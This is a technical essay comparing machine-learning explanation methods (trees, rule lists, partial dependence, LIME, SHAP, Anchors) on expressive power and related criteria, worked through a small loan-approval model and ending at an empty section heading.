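# Comparing interpretation methods on expressive power, translucency, portability and algorithmic complexity

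## The six methods and the origin of the four criteria

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of from a programmer's instructions. To predict which borrowers will repay, a bank can give a training algorithm several thousand past loans and their outcomes. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's outputs fit those outcomes. The trained model then takes a new applicant's features, such as income, debts and job, and returns a prediction. An explanation method takes a trained model, and often some data, and returns a statement about how the model behaves. This statement, called the explanation, can be a rule, a tree, a curve or a list of numbers.

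Researchers often compare explanation methods on four criteria. Expressive power is the form of an explanation and the range of model behaviour that form can describe. Translucency is how much a method relies on the model's internal structure and not only on its inputs and outputs. Portability is the range of models, tasks and data a method works with. Algorithmic complexity is the computation a method needs to produce an explanation. The criteria come from 1990s work on extracting rules from neural networks. Researchers now use them to compare quite different methods, including decision trees, rule lists, partial dependence, LIME, SHAP and Anchors.

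### Why a trained model may need explaining

Some models need no separate explanation method. Robnik-Šikonja points out in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (2018) that one can read a decision tree or a set of rules directly, though he doubts that this helps much once the tree or rule set is large. But most of the models that predict best are neural networks, support vector machines, and ensembles that combine the outputs of many smaller models. A loan officer could print out the parameters of such a model and still not see why an applicant was turned down.

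A good test score is not enough to show that such a model deserves trust. *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages* retells a case in which researchers compared two classifiers trained to recognise whether a text was about Christianity or atheism. Explanations revealed that the classifier with the better test score often relied on irrelevant words. However, an explanation describes the model, and the model may be wrong about the world. Robnik-Šikonja treats the correctness of an explanation as independent of the correctness of the model, so even a perfectly correct explanation of a bad loan model shows the bank only how the model decides, not which borrowers repay.

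Writers use the term "black box" in two ways. Robnik-Šikonja applies it to models whose workings give no readable account of their decisions. The other sense is more useful for comparing explanation methods. It covers any model, even a three-line program, that someone uses only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, whether or not they could inspect its workings.

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Robnik-Šikonja calls these "instance explanation" and "model explanation", and his methods produce the global kind by aggregating many local ones. A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, either over all inputs or near one input. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction.

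### A loan model with three features

The six methods are easiest to follow on a small model. Our example is a loan model with three yes/no features: A, the applicant has a stable job; B, the applicant has low debt; and C, the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower cannot. The model approves the loan if (A and B) or C. We use 1 for "yes" and "approve", and 0 for "no" and "reject". The features are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so the eight possible kinds of applicant are equally common.

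Five of the eight applicants get the loan: the four with a guarantor, and the one with a stable job and low debt but no guarantor. The model's average output is therefore 5/8. The model is simple enough to understand without an explanation method, so we can check every method's output against the model's full behavior.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features. Each applicant starts at the top, follows the branch that matches the answer to each test, and ends in a leaf that holds the prediction. To grow a tree, an algorithm has to decide which feature to test first. CART, a standard algorithm from 1984 that Duch describes in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are with the Gini index,

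$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the group that belongs to class $i$. A group with a single outcome has $G = 0$. The algorithm tries every possible split, averages the Gini index of the resulting groups, weighted by their size, and keeps the split with the lowest average.

On the loan model the full set of eight applicants has $G = 1 - (5/8)^2 - (3/8)^2 = 15/32$, or about 0.47. Splitting on A leaves a weighted average of 7/16, barely an improvement, and B gives the same figure. Splitting on C leaves 3/16, because everyone with a guarantor gets approval and that group is pure. So C comes first. Among the applicants without a guarantor, A and B then tie, and if the algorithm happens to take A the result is a tree with four leaves:

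- C is yes: approve.
- C is no and A is no: reject.
- C is no, A is yes and B is yes: approve.
- C is no, A is yes and B is no: reject.

The tree reproduces the model exactly. Trees built from real data rarely fit this well, and algorithms usually prune them afterwards to remove branches that reflect chance patterns in the training data.

### Rule lists

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is already a rule, a conjunction of conditions followed by a prediction. A rule list puts such rules in a fixed order, and the first rule whose conditions hold decides. For the loan model one can write:

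*If C, approve; else if A and B, approve; else reject.*

A rule's meaning depends partly on its position in the list. Only applicants without a guarantor reach the rule about jobs and debt, so the rule doesn't need to mention guarantors. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor, 2019) compares a rule list to a one-sided decision tree, in which one branch of every test ends immediately and only the other continues.

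A simple way to learn a rule list is to find a rule that covers many cases with the same outcome, set those cases aside, and repeat on the remainder. Here "if C" covers four approved applicants and no rejected ones. Of the four who remain, "A and B" picks out the only approved applicant, and the default covers the three who were rejected. Some newer algorithms search over whole lists instead of adding one rule at a time. Islam and colleagues mention the scalable Bayesian rule list, which is meant to balance accuracy, shortness and computing time.

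*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a systematic review, found that most of the methods it surveyed for extracting rules from other models return rule lists. It suggested that this may be because lists are easy to read and to compute with.

### The tree as the model and the tree as an imitation

A tree or rule list can be the model that makes the decisions, or it can be a surrogate that imitates another model. If a bank trains a tree on its records of past loans and uses it to decide applications, the tree is the model, and reading it gives an exact account of every decision. The bank could instead decide with a neural network and train a tree as a surrogate. That tree learns from the network's outputs rather than from borrowers' actual repayments, and its predictions can differ from the network's.

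The classic surrogate tree is TREPAN. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) grew it by feeding inputs to a trained network and using the classes it returned to choose splits. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has fewer training cases for each split as the tree gets deeper, whereas TREPAN can always get more by querying the network. According to Duch, it considers more than a thousand cases before choosing a split.

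Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, doubted that learning a tree from a network is worth the trouble. He argued that the network is itself not fully accurate and that the original training data are available to learn from instead. Duch, by contrast, thought that a black box that works well on one's data is worth using as an oracle for a tree. Both were looking for rules that predict well, and which approach produces better rules will vary with the data. Al Iqbal's objection doesn't apply if the aim is to explain the network that the bank actually uses, because a tree trained on the original data doesn't explain that network.

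A surrogate may misdescribe the model, as the loan example shows. Suppose the bank allows the surrogate only one test, to keep it readable. The best choice is "approve if C, otherwise reject", which matches the model on seven of the eight kinds of applicant. Its fidelity, or how closely the explanation matches the model, is therefore 7/8. It fails for the applicant with a stable job, low debt and no guarantor, giving her a clear but wrong account of what the model does.

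### Partial dependence

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001. It gives a curve for one feature, showing the model's average output as that feature takes each of its values. The procedure has three steps. Take a data set; set the chosen feature to one value in every row, leaving the other features as they are; run the model on all the altered rows and average the outputs. Then repeat for the next value. With $n$ rows, and $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ standing for the features of row $i$ other than feature $j$, the formula is

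$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}\right).$$

With C set to 0, the loan model approves only applicants with both A and B, which is one combination in four. With C set to 1, it approves everyone. The partial dependence for C therefore rises from 1/4 to 1. For A it rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because applicants without a stable job need a guarantor, which half have, while those with a stable job need either low debt or a guarantor, which three quarters have. The values for B are the same as for A.

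The rise of 1/4 for A is an average over four situations. A stable job changes the decision from rejection to approval if the applicant has low debt and no guarantor, and changes nothing in the other three situations. The related individual conditional expectation plot draws one line per row instead of the average, so it would show the single line that rises.

Partial dependence needs inputs but no true outcomes. *Model Interpretation*, a textbook chapter on explanation software for the R language, therefore says that the choice between training and test data matters less for partial dependence and Shapley values than for methods that measure a model's errors, which should run on fresh test data.

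### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It explains one prediction by fitting a simple surrogate around it. Starting from the input $x$ that needs explaining, LIME generates many altered versions $z$, asks the model for its output on each, gives every version a weight that falls with its distance from $x$, and fits a linear model $g$ to the weighted outputs. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

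$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall off, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the linear model short, usually by limiting its number of features.

It helps to begin with a version that leaves out the local part. Use all eight kinds of applicant once, give them equal weight and drop the penalty. Ordinary least squares then yields

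$$g = 0.25\,A + 0.25\,B + 0.75\,C,$$

with an intercept of 0. The coefficients equal the steps in the partial dependence curves, as they must when the features are independent and take two values. The fit is decent but not exact. For an applicant with a stable job and a guarantor but high debt, $g$ gives 1, which is right. For the applicant with a stable job, low debt and no guarantor it gives 0.5 where the model gives 1, and for someone with all three advantages it gives 1.25, a value that the model never returns.

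Because the weights are equal, this is a global surrogate, whereas LIME would centre the fit on one applicant. For the applicant who has all three features, suppose each changed answer halves a version's weight, so a version with two changed answers counts a quarter as much as the original. The coefficients are then 2/9 for A, 2/9 for B and 5/9 for C, with an intercept of 4/27. If each changed answer instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients shrink to about 0.08, 0.08 and 0.17. As this factor approaches zero, so do all three coefficients, because the applicant would still get the loan after any single change. The ranking of the features stays the same in this example, but the size of the coefficients depends on $\sigma$, which the user sets. LIME also normally draws its altered versions at random instead of listing them all, so two runs can differ.

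### Shapley values and SHAP

The obvious way to measure a feature's contribution is to hide it and see how much the prediction changes. Robnik-Šikonja describes a method called EXPLAIN that does this for one feature at a time, by averaging the model's outputs over the values the feature could have taken. The method works well on his own example, a model that computes the parity of three features (whether the number of ones is odd) and ignores a fourth. Hiding any of the three lowers the probability of the predicted class from 1 to 0.5, and hiding the fourth changes nothing.

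The one-at-a-time approach fails completely on the loan model. The earlier applicant has a stable job, low debt and a guarantor. The guarantor still secures the loan if either the job or the low debt is hidden, and the job and low debt together secure it if the guarantor is hidden. All three contributions are therefore zero, even though the model approved the loan. Robnik-Šikonja names disjunctions, conditions joined by "or", as a weakness of the approach, and this is a small example.

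The remedy is to hide features in all combinations. For a set $S$ of known features, let

$$v(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\right],$$

the model's average output when only the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others vary. For the applicant with all three features, $v$ is 5/8 when nothing is known. It is 3/4 if only A or only B is known, and 1 for C alone and for any two or three features. Now reveal the features one after another and record how much each moves the average. The amounts depend on the order, so take the mean over every order. As *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) puts the idea in plain words, a feature's contribution is the average of its contributions over all possible orderings. With three features there are six.

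| Order of revealing | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Mean | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 |

The means are the applicant's Shapley values, after a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. They add up to 3/8, exactly the distance from the base of 5/8 to this applicant's output of 1. The general formula groups together the orders that share the same set of earlier features. For $n$ features forming the set $N$,

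$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The values are specific to each applicant. The model also approves an applicant with a stable job and low debt but no guarantor, and for her A and B receive 7/24 each and C receives −5/24. The missing guarantor counts against her, but her job and low debt outweigh it.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known framework for such attributions, but it was not the first to apply Shapley values to predictions. Robnik-Šikonja describes an earlier method, IME, that examined all subsets of features and produced contributions that turned out to be Shapley values. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice people approximate the values by sampling or use shortcuts. KernelSHAP only queries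 the model, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME in 2018 with Anchors, which explains one prediction with a rule instead of a list of numbers. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the input in question, that is enough to hold the prediction in place almost regardless of the other features. Two quantities describe a candidate rule $R$ for an input $x$:

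$$\text{precision}(R) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } R\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(R) = P\bigl(z \text{ meets } R\bigr).$$

The user sets a precision threshold, say 0.95, and the method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach the threshold. It starts with the empty rule and adds conditions one at a time. For each promising candidate rule, it draws inputs that meet the conditions, queries the model and estimates the precision, until it has enough samples to be confident that a rule reaches the threshold.

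For the applicant with all three features, the empty rule has precision 5/8, the overall share of approvals. Adding "stable job" raises it to 3/4, which is still too low. "Has a guarantor" has precision 1 and coverage 1/2, because everyone with a guarantor gets the loan and half of all applicants have one. "Stable job and low debt" also has precision 1 but covers only a quarter of applicants, so the anchor is "has a guarantor". This applicant has two sufficient grounds for approval, and her anchor includes only one of them, whereas all three features had positive Shapley values. An applicant with a stable job and low debt but no guarantor would get the anchor "stable job and low debt" instead.

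### From rules for neural networks to explanation methods in general

The criteria for comparing the six methods predate the last four of them. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) thought that trained neural networks might not reach their full potential without some ability to explain. The remedy at the time was rule extraction, which derives from a trained network statements of the form "if $x_1$ and not $x_2$ and $x_5$, then class 1". According to El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, the first such method appeared in 1988 and many more followed in the 1990s. To organise this variety of methods, Andrews and colleagues proposed five criteria, which later writers call the ADT taxonomy after their initials.

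Expressive power was the kind of rule a technique extracted. Translucency was how much the technique used the network's internals, from treating the network as a black box to building rules neuron by neuron. Portability was how well the technique carried over to other network architectures and training regimes, and algorithmic complexity was how much computation it needed. The remaining criterion, rule quality, covered the rules' accuracy on new cases, their fidelity to the network, their consistency across networks trained on the same task, and their comprehensibility, usually judged by their number and length. Most extraction work had concentrated on feedforward networks, in which signals run in one direction only. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) refined the scheme and extended it to other kinds of network.

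Later summaries disagree on some of the criteria. Al Iqbal lists portability, as do El Mekkaoui and colleagues. Duch replaces it with "specialized network training schemes" and adds the treatment of linguistic variables. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) also lists the use of a specialised training scheme. The two criteria are related, since a technique that requires special training can't be applied widely, but they are not the same. Vocabulary has changed too, and some of the older literature calls a technique "local" if it works on individual neurons, not if it explains a single prediction.

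*Towards Interpretable ANNs* objects that the criteria overlap, especially expressive power and the quality of the rules, which depend strongly on each other. The loan example supports this objection. Even with perfect training, a surrogate restricted to one test could not exceed 7/8 fidelity, because the form of the explanation limited it. Adding the criteria up therefore risks counting the same information twice. The overlap is a weaker reason to drop any of them, because an explanation can still fit the model badly when its form could express the model's behaviour exactly.

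The criteria were extended in stages from rules to explanations in general. In *Explaining Predictive Model Decisions*, an encyclopedia entry about methods that work with any classifier, Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj (2014) already define expressive power, portability and quality for explanations, but their definitions still reflect the earlier work on rules. They define expressive power as "the language of extracted knowledge" and give if-then rules, fuzzy logic, first-order logic and finite state machines as the options. They leave out lists of weights, which their own kind of method returns. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) then set out properties for explanation methods in general in *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*, and Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* brought these properties to a wide readership.

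Molnar's 2018 chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* lists expressive power, translucency, portability and algorithmic complexity as properties of a method. The possible forms of an explanation now include weighted sums and natural language, and portability now refers to which machine-learning models a method can handle rather than which neural networks. The list no longer includes rule quality, but its four parts reappear in a separate list of nine properties of individual explanations, along with stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), certainty, degree of importance, novelty and representativeness. In 2019, Islam and colleagues repeated the scheme with small changes. They kept seven of the nine properties and defined portability by the number of models a method can handle rather than the range.

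Separating properties of methods from properties of explanations is useful because the two kinds need different evidence. One can largely establish LIME's portability by reading how LIME works, regardless of which applicant asks for a reason. Fidelity, however, varies by applicant. The equal-weight linear fit was exact for the person with a stable job, a guarantor and high debt, but off by a half for the one with a stable job, low debt and no guarantor. Representativeness, meaning how many cases an explanation covers, does not fit the division neatly. It is on Molnar's list for single explanations, but for Shapley values the method fixes it in advance at one case.

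Molnar cautions that it is not clear how to measure every property in the two lists correctly, and that researchers still need to work out how to calculate them. The underlying difficulty is the general lack of ground truth, which he raises at the start of his chapter. A predicted loan repayment can be checked against what the borrower did, but real data include no correct explanation to check against. Among the four method properties, only algorithmic complexity has obvious units, such as seconds or the number of queries to the model. Molnar describes translucency and portability as high or low without giving a scale, and for expressive power he gives only examples of possible forms.

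## Expressive power: what an explanation can say

*Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* illustrates expressive power with examples such as rules and weighted sums, which describe only the form of a method's output. People who call one method more expressive than another usually mean something more, perhaps that its explanations can represent more functions exactly, or the same functions more briefly. A method can easily be more expressive in one of these three senses but not in another, so a comparison that switches between them can rank the same two methods in either order.

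The rule types in the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues show the difference. An M-of-N rule has a form such as "if at least five of these ten conditions hold, approve". Ordinary if-then rules can represent the same functions, but this example would take 252 of them, one for every choice of five conditions out of ten. An oblique rule sets a limit on a weighted sum, for example "if twice the income minus three times the debt exceeds 10, approve". Oblique rules enlarge the set of functions that can be represented, because ordinary rules on numeric features cut the input space parallel to its axes, and a finite number of them can only approximate a slanted boundary.

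### Trees, lists and formulas

With yes/no features, decision trees, rule lists and and/or formulas can each represent every possible function if their size is unlimited. They differ in expressive power only when their size is limited. In *Learning Decision Lists*, Rivest (1987) proved that rule lists with at most $k$ conditions per rule can represent everything that a tree of depth $k$ can, as well as every "or of ands" with at most $k$ conditions in each "and" and every "and of ors" with at most $k$ in each "or". If $k$ is smaller than the number of features, these lists can also represent some functions that none of the other forms can with the same limit.

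Most of the proof shows how to translate one form into another. Joining the conjunctions for a tree's approving leaves with "or" gives a formula. That formula becomes a list when each conjunction is a rule that approves and the default rejects. The negation of an "and of ors" is an "or of ands", so an "and of ors" can be turned into a list by translating its negation in the same way and swapping the list's outcomes.

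The loan model, which approves if (A and B) or C, shows why lists are more expressive than trees. Its list needs at most two conditions per rule, but no tree of depth two can represent it, because an applicant without a guarantor (C) needs two further tests. Lists are also more expressive than formulas. Rivest gave an example with one condition per rule: if $x_1$, reject; else if $x_2$, approve; else if $x_3$, approve; else reject. Neither an "or" nor an "and" of single conditions can express this, because $x_1$ overrides the other two.

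Rivest's argument for larger $k$ contained a false step. *Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) gave a counterexample to it and then proved a stronger result. Their function outputs $x_1$, except when all the other features are 1, where it outputs the opposite of $x_1$. A decision list can represent this function with two conditions per rule, however many features there are. An and/or formula of either type needs at least one group that contains every feature.

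However, $k$ limits the number of conditions in each rule but not the number of rules. A tree of depth $k$ has at most $2^k$ leaves, while a list may have a rule for every combination of up to $k$ conditions. Rivest noted that one can always fit a sample by turning each example into a rule, but called such lists uninteresting because they are as long as the data.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

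A weighted sum of the features is more limited, because making it longer never makes it exact. The best sum for the loan model is the equal-weight fit from before, $0.25A + 0.25B + 0.75C$. Over the eight kinds of applicant, the model's output has a variance of 15/64 and the sum's output has a variance of 11/64. The sum therefore explains 11/15 of the variance, or about 73%, whereas the four-leaf tree matches the model exactly.

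The missing 4/15 consists of interactions, cases in which the effect of one feature depends on another. A functional decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA, makes them visible. It writes the model as a constant plus a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on up to all features together:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S), \qquad f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x_T).$$

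*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses this decomposition to relate a wide range of explanation methods. If the features are independent, the variances of the decomposition's terms add up to the variance of the function. The loan model's variance is 15/64, of which C alone contributes 9/64, and A, B, each of the three pairs and the three-way term contribute 1/64 each. Adding the pairs to the weighted sum would raise the share of variance it explains from 11/15 to 14/15.

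The three weights don't reproduce the model's output exactly, but they do reproduce its decisions. A loan officer who approves everyone whose sum is at least 0.5 agrees with the model on all eight kinds of applicant. The shortfall therefore matters only if the sum is read as the model's output.

### Approve if exactly one holds

No threshold helps with a model that approves an applicant if exactly one of A (a stable job) and B (low debt) is true. The partial dependence for A is flat because half of applicants get the loan either way. Without a stable job, the half with low debt get it, and with a stable job, the other half do. The partial dependence for B is flat for the same reason. The best linear fit has zero weight on both features and explains none of the variance. Changing either feature always reverses the decision, but someone who looked only at the two curves would conclude that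 the model ignores its inputs.

Shapley values do give each feature a nonzero contribution. For the applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, whom the model rejects, the average output of 1/2 stays the same when the first feature is revealed and falls to 0 when the second is. Each feature therefore contributes 0 in one order and −1/2 in the other, for an average of −1/4. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* stresses that order matters for models of this kind, and describes Break Down, a method that reports contributions for a particular order. Here Break Down would attribute the entire drop to whichever feature came last.

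But the two values of −1/4 don't identify the model. The table compares it with two others, whose outputs are scores.

| Applicant | Exactly one of A and B | $1-(A+B)/2$ | $2(1-A)(1-B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average output | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values at A = 1, B = 1 | −1/4, −1/4 | −1/4, −1/4 | −1/4, −1/4 |

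All three models treat A and B alike, so the two features must split the gap between 0 and 1/2 equally, and their Shapley values are the same in every model. Yet if A drops from 1 to 0, the output rises by 1 in one model, by 1/2 in another and not at all in the last. The output for the applicant with neither feature also differs between models, which keeps the average at 1/2. The Shapley values do give some information if outputs have to lie between 0 and 1, because that rules out the last model and means the rise must be between 1/2 and 1.

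LIME can distinguish the three if its neighbourhood is narrow enough. If each changed answer cuts a version's weight to a tenth, the coefficients for A, in the order of the table, are about −0.82, −0.5 and −0.18, which ranks the effects correctly. If each changed answer only halves the weight, the coefficients are −1/3, −1/2 and −2/3, which reverses the ranking.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general version of this ambiguity in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem concerns questions about what the model would do if one feature changed a little and the others stayed the same, such as whether a higher income would raise the score, or whether the score responds to a feature at all. The theorem has premises about the method, the data and the models.

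The method has to be complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over a baseline distribution:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, then feature $j$ gets the attribution it would get if its own function $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP satisfies both properties, at least in the common version that fills in hidden features without regard to the known ones. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input, also satisfies both, but LIME and the plain gradient do not.

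The theorem requires the features to be continuous around the input being explained, and the baseline distribution to include some values outside the small interval of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem does not cover the loan model, with its yes/no answers.

For any behaviour inside the interval, the class of possible models must contain models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with the common ReLU activation meet this condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods recover their behaviour correctly.

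Now suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two candidate behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Call the worst-case chance of recognising the one specificity and the worst-case chance of recognising the other sensitivity. A coin flip, fair or biased, achieves a sum of exactly 1. The theorem states that no decision rule based on the attributions can exceed it:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

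The proof is short. For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, completeness and linearity together give

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)].$$

A model can behave in any way inside the interval and still receive any attribution, because we can attach a straight ramp outside the interval and choose its slope to give the average $E[f_j(X_j)]$ the value needed. A rising model and a falling model can therefore receive the same attribution, and nothing computed from that number can tell them apart.

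A simpler calculation in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows how distant data can affect a person's explanation. The model is $x_1 - x_2^2$, and the person has $x_2 = 4$. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the feature's Shapley value is $13 - 16 = -3$. If the spread is from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The model is the same in both cases, and raising $x_2$ lowers the person's output at a rate of 8, so it would be a mistake to take the positive value as advice to raise $x_2$.

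A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary trained networks have this problem, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied single features by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. This is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived functions, at least for small local changes.

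The Shapley value can still be a valid way to divide the gap between an output and the average among the features. For questions about how changing a feature affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly.

### Adding interactions

The usual reply to the exactly-one-of-two example is to report interactions as well. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) calls Shapley values "limited in expressivity" because they cannot show synergy or redundancy between features, and points to n-Shapley values, which add interaction terms for groups of up to $n$ features. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives the practical example of a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The matches between parts of the image and parts of the text matter here, and values for single parts do not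 capture them.

Fumagalli and colleagues explain that, in a functional decomposition, a feature's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. For the loan applicant with all three advantages, A's own term is 1/8. Its pair terms with B and C are 1/8 and −1/8, so its shares of them cancel. The three-way term is −1/8, of which A gets a third. The total is $1/8 - 1/24 = 1/12$, the same Shapley value as before. Splitting the interactions this way loses the information about which features acted together.

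Reporting the terms separately resolves the ambiguity in the table above. At A = 1 and B = 1, the exactly-one model has terms of 0 for each feature and −1/2 for the pair. The model $1-(A+B)/2$ has −1/4 for each feature and 0 for the pair, and $2(1-A)(1-B)$ has −1/2 for each feature and +1/2 for the pair.

Reporting interactions doesn't get around the impossibility theorem. The models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof are sums of one-feature functions, so they have no interactions to report, and single-feature numbers already can't tell them apart. Plotting each whole function $f_j$ as a curve would separate them. For these models, that curve is the partial dependence curve up to a constant. Partial dependence therefore succeeds on the theorem's counterexamples, where SHAP fails, but misses the exactly-one model completely.

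Scores for pairs of features can still miss or misrepresent interactions among three. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, studied a model that returns 1 if an odd number of three features are 1. All the model's structure lies in the three-way term. Some pairwise scores, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, return zero for every pair. Others, including the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4, which look like pair effects that the model doesn't have. Aghilar and colleagues present this as an exact failure on one minimal model and make no claim about all models.

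The Shapley interaction index also averages over situations, just as the Shapley value does. For A and B it takes

$$v(S \cup \{A,B\}) - v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S \cup \{B\}) + v(S)$$

with the remaining features absent and with them present, and averages the results. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) works through the function $ab(1-z)$, which is the loan model without its separate term for the guarantor. If "absent" means that a feature is set to 0, the expression is 1 without a guarantor and 0 with one, so the index is 1/2. But for an applicant who has a guarantor, job and debt make no difference at all, together or separately.

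Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single score with three. They measure how much a feature improves the prediction when added to each possible set of other features. The smallest gain is the unique score, the gain from the feature alone minus the smallest gain is the redundant score, and the largest gain minus the gain alone is the synergy score. With their squared-error loss, for the applicant with all three advantages, the guarantor scores 0 for unique, 3/8 for redundant and 0 for synergy, because it closes the whole gap alone but adds nothing once job and debt are known. The stable job scores 0, 1/8 and 1/8, since part of its value appears only in combination with low debt. These scores match the structure of the rule better than the Shapley values do, but they don't show which other features a feature is redundant or synergistic with.

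The complete decomposition avoids all these losses. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) derived an explicit formula for it that works for categorical features, even dependent ones. That matters for loans, where job and debt are related. The decomposition is unique if every combination of categories can occur. If some combinations never do, several decompositions fit the model equally well, and Ferrere and colleagues prefer those with low-order terms. They found that terms for single features and pairs are often enough to reconstruct the model in practice. The full decomposition has up to $2^n$ terms for $n$ features, which makes it harder to compute and to read.

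### LIME and Anchors on the same text

Lopardo and Garreau (2022) show how much the form of an explanation matters when the model is known. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, they applied LIME and Anchors to simple classifiers that label restaurant and film reviews as positive. One classifier, which has the same form as the loan model but uses words as features, returned "positive" if a review contained two specific words, or if it contained a third.

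For a review containing all three words, LIME gave the two words in the pair equal positive weights and the third word a higher one. Anchors returned only the third word, because it is enough on its own and makes a shorter rule than the pair. Lopardo and Garreau had expected both methods to highlight the same words, since all three seem important for the decision. Because Anchors leaves out the pair, it can also give the same explanation for different models. In one of Lopardo and Garreau's examples, it correctly returned "good" both for a classifier that looks only for "good" and for one that also accepts "not" together with "bad".

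LIME's weights have the opposite gap. The equal-weight fit to the loan model has the same coefficients as a model that really computes $0.25A + 0.25B + 0.75C$, so a reader can't tell from the three numbers that a guarantor is enough and a stable job is not.

Some of the differences come from sampling and have little to do with expressive power. For a classifier that requires both "very" and "good", "very" dropped out of the anchor when the review contained it five times instead of four. Anchors deletes each occurrence independently with probability 1/2, so at least one of four copies remains with probability 15/16, or about 0.94, just under the usual precision threshold of 0.95. With five copies, the probability is 31/32, or about 0.97, so "good" alone meets the threshold. LIME removes all copies of a word at once and is unaffected.

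Lopardo and Garreau also scored both methods on logistic models, which add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold. The score was the overlap between the words in the explanation and the words that contribute most to the sum. LIME did better, while Anchors scored 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on the film site IMDB. This measure favors LIME because the reference answer is itself a ranking of weights. An anchor is a sufficient set of words, and Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge that these need not be the most important ones. A test of which words guarantee the label would require information that LIME doesn't provide.

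### Is more expressive better?

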